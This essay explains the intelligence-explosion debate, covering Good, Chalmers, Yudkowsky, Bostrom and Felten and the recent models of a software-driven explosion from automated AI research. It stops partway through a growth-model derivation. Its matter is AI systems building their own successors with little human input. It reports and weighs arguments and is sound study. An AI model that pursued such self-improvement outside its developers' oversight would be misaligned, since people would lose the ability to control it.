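# The intelligence explosion: whether AI that builds better AI could set off runaway progress, and what would limit it

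## What an intelligence explosion is, and the ideas needed to discuss it

An intelligence explosion is a possible period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems become so useful for building AI systems that years of progress happen in months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965 for what he thought would follow once a machine could outdo people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. It has not happened so far. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady. Whether an intelligence explosion could happen has become a practical question because AI companies now give much of their own programming and research work to the systems they build.

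### The loop

Intelligence produces knowledge, including knowledge of how intelligence works. Knowledge produces power in the form of tools, money and computing hardware. People or machines can then use both to build greater intelligence, which produces more knowledge, and the cycle repeats.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of the idea, argued on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog in 2007 that intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that produces minds smarter than the smartest humans "closes the loop". His example did not require AI. People with computer interfaces in their brains would probably use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. He distinguished this core claim from the much stronger claim that the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. On the stronger claim, each improvement leads, on average,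 to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process goes far past human ability before it meets physical limits. Many people accept that the loop exists but doubt the chain reaction.

Older technologies have weaker loops of the same kind. Engineers run chip-design software on the best chips they can get, so a better chip helps them design the next one. But a faster chip shortens their wait for simulations without adding more engineers, and progress in chips, like progress in farming, has depended on a steadily growing research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by an economist at the AI-measurement organisation METR, reports that across traditional industries, a 1 percent rise in the stock of know-how raises the pace of new discoveries by well under 1 percent if the research effort stays the same.

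An AI system that can do research in effect adds another engineer to the staff that designs AI. No earlier technology, including chips, enlarged its own design staff. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI systems take over more of the tasks in AI research, each advance in software speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next advance. They estimate that if AI did all of this work, efficiency gains at today's pace would enlarge the automated research staff 100-fold over months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by that factor. Progress would increase by less than the staff did, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some problems are hard to divide.

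### How developers build an AI system, and where AI can help

The leading AI systems today are large language models. Each consists of a very large set of numbers and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts each next word, or part of a word, in a passage, and the computer adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. Developers then train the model further on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or programming. The model makes many attempts, and training reinforces the ones that succeed. A large training run can take three months or more. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference.

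Training and inference both use compute, meaning computing hardware and the operations it performs. Developers can improve a model by using more compute to train it, by giving it more or better data, or by finding better algorithms, the methods by which it learns and runs. Methods are commonly compared by their algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 700 since 2019 on one simple measure, the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released that year. The compute that developers put into training has also grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth models of AI research represent the overall state of the methods as a single quantity called software quality, written *A*.

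*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides the work of an AI company's staff into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and monitoring the training. Research means choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding which idea to try next. Experiments take a lot of compute, because testing an idea usually means training a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final training runs of released models. The rest was experimental compute, which is used to test ideas. Any input to this work (researchers, experiments, data, training compute, compute for running AI assistants) can become a bottleneck, meaning that it limits the whole process however much the others improve.

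AI can help build better AI through both software and hardware. In software, it can improve the algorithms, data and code and help run the research, and a company can use a better model to develop the next one almost immediately. In hardware, AI already assists with chip design, but turning a better design into working chips takes years of manufacturing and construction. Revenue links the two, since a more capable model earns more, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is self-evidently at work within individual firms already, though they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the software ones.

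### Measuring capability

Judging whether AI progress is speeding up requires a way to measure it, and the available measures are rough. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The scale has no natural zero, so differences between scores matter more than the scores themselves. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

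METR's time horizon instead measures the length of task, in the hours a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's headline figures use a rate of 50 percent. Anthropic reports a horizon of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. A model with a 12-hour horizon fails about half the time on tasks of that length, so it can't be relied on for them. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model itself works. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could report only a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, because that is near the top of what its tasks can measure.

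### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about an explosion often turn on the shape of a curve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that covers the main cases. Let *A* be some measure of AI capability, and let its rate of growth depend on its present level:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here *k* is a constant and the exponent *p* sets the strength of the feedback. If *p* = 0, there is no feedback and *A* grows linearly, by the same amount every year. If *p* = 1, *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *p* is above 1, *A* grows hyperbolically, by a percentage that rises as *A* rises. The table shows all three cases, each starting at *A* = 1 with an initial growth rate of 0.1 a year (so *k* = 0.1).

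| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 | no value |
| 20 | 3.0 | 7.4 | no value |

The exponential column keeps doubling about every seven years. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes five years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within ten years. The difference between the two columns is easy to miss for most of that decade.

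The hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 − t/10), divides by zero at year 10. At year 20 it gives −1, which is meaningless as a level of capability. The formula can't describe growth from year 10 onward, so something outside the equation must have taken over by then. Physicists treat infinities in their own models the same way, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. Chan and colleagues name some of the limits that would intervene, such as the need to solve certain problems in sequence and the maximum speed of hardware. They add that economists have checked models of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

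A hyperbola can still describe growth well for a while. If capability followed one until it had risen a thousandfold and then levelled off, an intelligence explosion would have happened. Some other functions also outgrow every exponential, but stay finite at every date.

Economists would call the exponent *p* an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Progress speeds up if *p* is above 1, while below 1 AI still improves, but by a smaller percentage each year unless outside inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues stress that *p* may change, since AI might speed up one part of the research, exhaust the gains from that part, and produce only a temporary burst of growth.

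### The words and their meanings

Writers on this subject use the same few terms for different things. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Anthropic saw early signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and called this recursive self-improvement. In an essay a month later, Anthropic reserved the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and added that "we are not there yet". Scientific American, covering that essay, described systems that build their successors "with little human input", a definition between the other two. A reader of all three could conclude that the process had begun, was close, or was some way off.

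| Term | Who uses it so | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Cunningham and colleagues | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time |
| Intelligence explosion | Chan and colleagues | AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less |
| Recursive self-improvement | Anthropic | An AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy |
| Recursive self-improvement | Scientific American | AI systems design and build their successors with little human input |
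| Recursive self-improvement | Axios | AI contributes to speeding up AI research |
| Recursive self-improvement | Ord | AI helps to build better AI, to any degree, whether the gains explode or fizzle out |

From here on, "intelligence explosion" has the meaning Chan and colleagues give it, and "growth to infinity in finite time" is written out in full. "Recursive self-improvement" means, in a broad sense close to Ord's, that AI systems help make better AI systems, which contribute more in turn, with or without human help. "Self-sustaining acceleration", a term from Cunningham and colleagues, means AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware.

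None of these guarantees the next. Recursive self-improvement in the broad sense is under way now, but its gains could shrink with every round. A company can speed up its progress by buying more chips, but that acceleration would not be self-sustaining. Chan and colleagues regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by software. Such acceleration would not be sufficient, because progress could keep speeding up for decades without ever fitting a year's advances into a month.

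Automating research may not cause an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in the models of Cunningham and colleagues it may not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or if some input runs short. They also distinguish research that AI could do as well as people at the same cost from research that AI actually does, because slow adoption or regulation might keep people doing the work.

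The word "singularity" is also ambiguous. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that people used it for three different theses, that technological change accelerates along smooth and predictable curves, that nobody can predict what will happen after smarter-than-human minds arrive, and that intelligence improves itself in the feedback loop Good described. In growth models, it refers more narrowly to the date when a curve goes to infinity.

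### Where people disagree

On the classic view, held by Good and Yudkowsky, machines smarter than people would keep designing smarter ones, and the process would end very far above human intelligence. Chan and colleagues make a newer, more modest claim. They think that advances in software alone, with little change in hardware, might compress years of AI progress into months, and they leave open how far it would go. A third group expects AI to speed up research without an explosion, because limits on compute and data, and the tasks that AI does badly, would slow the rest of the research. Other sceptics doubt the earlier steps of the loop. They think that gaining knowledge also requires experiments, which run at the pace of the physical world, and that gaining power also requires factories, supply chains and other people's consent, so even a vastly intelligent machine might change things slowly.

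Much of the disagreement is over how fast research gets harder compared with how fast AI adds to the research effort, how much compute and data each advance needs, and how much of the research AI already does. The length of each round of improvement also matters, because a loop that includes a three-month training run cannot repeat every week. Physics sets some limit on progress, though perhaps a very high one. Governments, companies or the AI systems themselves might also choose to slow the process down.

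## The case that smarter machines would keep building smarter ones

### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject. I. J. Good described how this could happen in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected "explosive" progress in science from that point.

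Later writers quote the version of the argument in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would be better than its human makers at designing its successors. Good concluded that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

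Most of Good's argument is true by definition. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it would be a better designer than they are, so it could design something better than the best machine they could build, and therefore better than itself. That establishes one round of improvement. An explosion needs many rounds, with gains that don't shrink too fast, and Good's premises leave the size of the gains open. The first machine might improve on itself by 1 percent and its successor by a hundredth of a percent. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he doesn't argue that the gains would stay large enough.

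Good was less certain in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, perhaps because a brain with too many neurons would be impossible to organise. He still thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. His dates for the first machine were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. The missed dates suggest he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't test his claim about what would happen once it existed.

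### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that an opponent would have to say which part fails. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

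1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. Each step of his argument holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention, and thinks a lack of motive is the most likely. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if years of progress never fit into months.

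Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should produce it faster. He defines intelligence here by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside whether such a system would be conscious.

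The second premise depends on how people first make AI, because some methods are easier to extend than others. Biological reproduction makes human-level intelligence, but doing it better doesn't produce geniuses. A perfect emulation of a brain is likewise only as clever as that brain. A learning algorithm can be extended, because its makers can improve it or run it for longer. Chalmers expects AI to come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to one. An opponent would have to hold that human intelligence is at or near the limit of what anyone can build, and Chalmers finds no good reason to believe that.

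Chalmers argues for the third premise, Good's explosion, by mathematical induction. If the first AI+ system, AI₁, and each of its successors can create a system significantly more intelligent than itself, then AI₁ creates AI₂, AI₂ creates AI₃, and eventually one of them is superintelligent.

All this assumes that one scale can rank the intelligence of every system. Chalmers's paper defines his three terms, although the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define them in a talk. The paper also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. This version needs only some capacity, such as programming, that grows in proportion as systems use it to build their successors. Other abilities then improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers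 thinks such a correlation is more plausible for the ability to do science than for the capacity to be happy. A system could in principle become vastly better at writing AI software and only slightly better at diplomacy.

### The proportionality thesis

The induction works only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a system 10 percent more intelligent than its maker can build a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and each successor can do the same, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers suggests a hundredfold increase as the figure for superintelligence.

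In his example of diminishing returns, the gains run 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. Each system is better than the one before, and the series never ends, but the total gain never passes about 21 percent.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He answers that small differences in ability seem to make large differences to what people design. He suggests that Turing's abilities were not so far above the average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. If so, a 10 percent gain in intelligence might produce a successor with a gain of more than 10 percent. The comparison is suggestive at best, because Turing also had an education, colleagues and good timing in the history of mathematics, and one person's invention can't show that the gains would continue over dozens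 of rounds of machines designing their successors.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a rise from 1 to 10 to 100 to 1,000 becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, so exponential growth becomes linear. The thesis therefore has little content until someone specifies what intelligence measures.

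### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis "the key issue". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn it into a question that evidence could help answer. He asked how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it invests its work in larger brains, faster brains or better mental algorithms, and called this the return on cognitive reinvestment.

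Yudkowsky compared AI improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to, and he used it for the average number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including itself, before the process stops. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred. Yudkowsky described a "fizzle" with *k* well below 1, a "combustion" with *k* slightly above 1, and an explosion with *k* far above 1 and quick reinvestment. In the combustion case, AI grows with the world economy, which is roughly the view he attributed to the economist Robin Hanson.

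The speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between generations as well as on *k*. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late. A pile that reached the same *k* without those neutrons would have doubled its count every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expected AI to resemble the faster case because it could rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

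Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. If each step up in intelligence needed ten times the effort of the one before, the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken about ten times as long as the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it didn't. Human intelligence also didn't need an enormous brain. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with about six times the prefrontal cortex, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability came from better neural algorithms.

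He makes a subtler argument from the growth of hominid brains. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 percent instead of 20. If more thinking were of little further use, evolution should have kept the energy saving and made the brain smaller. But over hominid history, brains grew as their algorithms improved, so larger brains must have been worth the extra energy, and better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists see the same effect in lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

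This is reasonable evidence against the view that every modest gain in intelligence needs a vast increase in hardware, but weaker evidence for an explosion. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of periods "incredibly oversimplified", and he notes that selection pressure for intelligence was probably rising over time, so equal periods needn't mean equal effort. Evolution also improved brains from outside, while an explosion requires minds to improve themselves. To apply the evolutionary record to self-improvement, he supposes that each step would be as hard as it was for evolution, but that the mind's own ability would now set the pace. On those assumptions, a system too weak to take the first steps would get stuck, while one able to take them would improve faster and faster.

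The human advantage may have come mostly from language, which lets people pool what they know. A species can gain that ability only once, and a machine smarter than people might find no further step of similar value. Yudkowsky takes this objection seriously and admits that records of past growth can hardly settle it. But he doubts that a species as young as ours has already gained nearly all the benefits of sharing knowledge. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, and some never manage to learn linear algebra. Machines that could copy skills from one to another might benefit much more.

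Computer chess gives him mixed evidence. Multiplying a program's computing power by a given factor lets it search only a fixed number of moves deeper, which seems to add a fixed number of points to its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. That looks like sharply diminishing returns to hardware. Better software brought much larger gains. By his figures, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700, while Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 on an ordinary processor with about a fifth of the computing speed. A gap of that size gives the stronger player an expected score of about 95 percent. Better algorithms can therefore greatly improve play without better chips, but people wrote those algorithms. Skill at chess doesn't help a program write chess programs, so the history of computer chess contains no feedback loop to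 measure.

### What a digital mind could do that a brain cannot

People have been getting better at science for centuries without causing an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's explanation is that they couldn't use their advances to improve the human brain. Agriculture, writing and computers all raised what people could do, while brain size, neuron speed and the brain's basic algorithms stayed almost the same. Defenders of the argument think software would remove this limit in several ways.

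Speed is the simplest advantage to measure. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, while computer processors carry out billions of operations a second. In 1962 Good expected electronic components to run about a million times as fast as neurons. A mind that thought faster could in principle design its next processor sooner. Chalmers works through an extreme case in which each generation takes two years of the designer's subjective time and yields a machine twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. In calendar time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so in theory infinitely many fit into four years. Hyperbolic growth likewise fits infinitely many doublings into a finite time.

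Yudkowsky puts less weight on speed. He observes that the dominant species on Earth isn't the one with the fastest neurons, and he thinks sped-up humans would still fall short of superintelligence. But Chalmers argues that even with diminishing returns, a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion.

Each human expert takes decades to train, but anyone with enough hardware can run a second copy of a trained program immediately. Copies could also exchange information far faster than people can talk, an advantage Good noticed when he compared machines with human committees, which have to use "the slow medium of speech". In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds that engineers can enlarge a machine's memory and processing power, while the skull and blood supply limit the brain's.

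The most important advantage for the proportionality thesis is editable code. A mind that can read and change its own design doesn't have to build each improvement on top of an old, awkward structure, as evolution had to. Yudkowsky thinks there is a lot to improve, since most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, despite having some hundred trillion connections in their brains. Today's large language models fit this picture only in part. Engineers can copy them and change the training program freely, but most of the models' ability lies in numbers set by training, and nobody can yet rewrite those at will to make a model cleverer. A redesign usually means more training, which adds cost and delay.

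These advantages make a large gain over human researchers more plausible, though such gains may not repeat. A company that switches from human researchers to a million fast copies gets an enormous increase in research effort, but only once. Later gains must come from improving the copies, running more of them or making them faster.

### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put both sides of the problem into one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives as:

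Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people and machines put into making an AI system smarter. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed per unit of improvement. At first, almost all the effort comes from people. If they supply nine units and the system supplies one, doubling the system's contribution raises the total by only a tenth. The feedback becomes strong once the system supplies most of the effort.

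Suppose the system does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power equals its intelligence, which starts at 1. If recalcitrance starts at 10, intelligence initially grows at a rate of 1/10, or 10 percent a year. The growth rate after that depends on how recalcitrance changes.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Yearly rate of gain at intelligence 1 | At 2 | At 4 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
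| Stays at 10 | 0.1 (10%) | 0.2 (10%) | 0.4 (10%) | Exponential |
| Doubles with each doubling (10, 20, 40) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.1 (5%) | 0.1 (2.5%) | Linear |
| Halves with each doubling (10, 5, 2.5) | 0.1 (10%) | 0.4 (20%) | 1.6 (40%) | Hyperbolic |

In all three cases the system does all the research on itself, and in the middle one it never speeds up.

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level machines to superintelligence slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* found his case for the faster versions weak. Bostrom expected low recalcitrance mainly because of "overhangs", stocks of computing hardware or written knowledge that a new system could take over as soon as it was able to use them. The reader replied that the field had probably used up both already, and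 that each could help only once anyway. That would leave the argument dependent on a huge rise in optimization power. The criticism is fair, because more effort speeds up progress only if difficulty doesn't rise along with it. The equation can't be used to predict whether it will, since it gives no independent way to measure recalcitrance.

### Felten's logarithm

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten suggested, by analogy with chess, that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence might bring only linear growth in its skill at designing machines. On the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs since the 1980s. The ratings had risen in nearly a straight line, even though computing power and the performance of the algorithms had both grown exponentially.

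Skill at design would then be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. If that skill determines how much intelligence the machines gain each year, the equation is:

dI/dt = c × log(I)

With a base-10 logarithm, *c* equal to 1 and a starting intelligence of 10, the machine gains 1 point in intelligence a year at first. At 100 it gains 2 points a year and at 1,000 it gains 3, so its growth rate falls from 10 percent a year to 0.3 percent. After a long time *T*, intelligence is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is, as Felten says, barely more than linear. The machine keeps improving itself forever without an explosion.

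Felten called it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, but he didn't claim to have proved it. He based his view on complexity theory, the study of how far extra computation can advance a goal, and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

Yudkowsky had considered a similar argument five years earlier, with even less favourable returns. Suppose a million units of mental work produce an improvement of log(1,000,000), or 6 units. Reinvesting those 6 raises the next return to only about 6.000003, so the process stalls at once. He replied that if returns were this poor, there should already be evidence of it. Hominids should have needed immense brains or ever longer stretches of evolution, but they didn't. Chip engineers made processors exponentially faster with the same human brains throughout. Intel had to spend exponentially more on research to do it, but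 computing power grew faster than the spending. He argued that if improvements became difficult enough to stop self-improving machines, the difficulty should have stopped the engineers too, unless it happened to rise more steeply just when machines took over.

The chip record is good evidence against the claim that research always yields logarithmic returns, but it doesn't show that designing minds is like designing chips. Yudkowsky's own survey also includes a case that favours Felten. Yudkowsky suspects that in many sciences, exponentially growing investment has produced a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He concluded that no single law covers every field.

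The trend in the chess data also depends on the choice of scale. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with a 100-point lead should beat the weaker player 64 percent of the time, and each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A program that gains a steady number of points each year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of chess skill, and it may be, but no one has an equally natural measure of skill at designing AI.

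A more important assumption links the chess data to the equation. Felten assumes that a given level of design skill adds a fixed *amount* of intelligence each year, but it might instead add a fixed *percentage*, as research on chips did for decades. The next table compares both assumptions with ordinary linear and exponential growth. Every row starts with an intelligence of 10 and a gain of 1 point a year.

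| What determines the yearly gain | Years from 10 to 100 | Years from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount (linear) | 90 | 900 |
| An amount that rises with log intelligence (Felten) | 55 | 340 |
| A fixed percentage (exponential) | 23 | 23 |
| A percentage that rises with log intelligence | 16 | 9 |

The last row uses the same logarithm as Felten's, and growth still speeds up forever, though it never becomes infinite in finite time. So poor returns to intelligence aren't enough to prevent an explosion. Further progress must also get harder, fast enough that each improvement adds an amount rather than a percentage.

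### The premise that carries the conclusion

Someone can consistently believe that machines will one day surpass people at every intellectual task, including AI design, and still reject the intelligence explosion. Good's conclusion also requires the proportionality thesis, which holds that each gain in the ability to design AI produces a gain of at least about the same percentage in the next system. This must remain true from roughly human level to far beyond it. For the rise to happen within months, each round must also be short.

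Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for some class of systems, over perhaps a hundred generations. Seven successive doublings would multiply ability by more than a hundred. But there is little room for the gains to shrink. If ability grows by 10 percent in the first round, 5 percent in the second, 3.3 percent in the third, 2.5 percent in the fourth, and so on, it still rises without limit, but a hundredfold increase takes more than ten billion billion rounds.

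Later defenders have claimed less than Good did. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that if people create human-level AI, there is "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Felten's equation is enough to refute Good's "unquestionably", because it describes a coherent case in which the returns to self-improvement let it continue without exploding. A critic of the weaker claim must also show that such returns are likely. Thorstad (2022) attempts this in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that the growth assumptions behind the case are scientifically implausible and that Chalmers and Bostrom do not defend them successfully.

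## The case that software alone could start an explosion

Neither Good nor Chalmers had a way to test the proportionality thesis. A newer argument replaces "intelligence" with quantities that researchers can estimate, such as how much compute an AI system needs and how many people work on reducing that amount. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that once AI can do all AI research, better software could speed up progress even if nobody added another chip.

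Chan and colleagues took up the argument in a September 2026 paper. Its 22 authors include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper isn't independent support for their earlier one.

### Why software comes first

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion have often asked whether AI could design and build better chips quickly enough. Eth and Davidson avoid the question by assuming the hardware stays fixed. They count everything else as software, including a model's structure, training methods and data, and the "scaffolding", the programs that let a model use tools or work through a task in stages.

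Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work. AI research is mainly digital and has many clear measures of success, and the companies have unmatched records of how their own staff do it. An AI system can change a training program, run a test and see whether the change helped, whereas in biology it might have to wait for a slow and expensive experiment. Companies can also use a better model to help develop the next one immediately, without waiting for a factory to produce anything.

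AI software was improving quickly even when people did all the research. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, they cite an estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Including improvements made after the main training run, they estimate a doubling about every six months. Software in general has not improved as consistently as recent AI. They also cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the classes had barely improved on large problems over several decades.

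### An automated workforce of 20 million

Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In March 2025, Eth and Davidson estimated that a company with enough hardware to train a leading model could then use that hardware to run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies rises as models grow. Under a standard rule for dividing up training compute, a company with a hundred times as much compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much compute to run, so the company can run ten times as many copies.

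Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the workforce more directly. Models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. To find how many tokens make up a day of research, they use a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced an average of 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives:

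10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

That is the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about a factor of ten in either direction. The workforce would be 2 million if a researcher's daily work takes 5 million tokens, and 200 million if it takes 50,000. Today the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

The figure measures computing capacity, and the expert-level systems that would use it don't exist yet. Reaching it would also take all the compute OpenAI now uses to serve its customers. The most important assumption is that an expert-level system would need about as much compute to run as today's models. Eth and Davidson point out that the first systems able to do all AI research might instead have to "think" for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case even 10 million of them would do the work of only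 a few thousand people. If a researcher's day took a thousand times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, their figure of 20 million would fall to 20,000.

Eth and Davidson expect such a handicap to disappear soon. With efficiency doubling every six months, a thousandfold gap would close in ten doublings, or five years, and they think progress would be faster by then.

### When each round gets shorter

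A huge workforce makes research faster, but progress keeps speeding up only if the workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same hardware can run two copies. The table compares a "fizzle", in which each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, with an explosion, in which each takes one and a half times as many.

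| Doubling of efficiency | Copies at work | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If each doubling took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every round would last two months and growth would be exponential. If each took fewer than twice as many, the rounds would get shorter, and in the explosion column infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

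### The growth model

Chan and colleagues express the same contest with an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is software quality and *E* is research effort, meaning the amount of work that people or AI systems put in. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly more effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace. It is lower if researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

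growth rate = E^λ / A^β

If effort stays the same, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β. Human research staffs have to keep growing to prevent this slowdown.

Under full automation, effort depends on the software itself. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many, so *E* is proportional to *A*, or E = kA. Better software might instead reduce the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability, in which case a company could train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that these gains in ability also raise the effective number of researchers in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". It could err in either direction. For example, they note that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, in which case a gain in ability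 would be worth more than they assume.

Replacing *E* with *kA* gives:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

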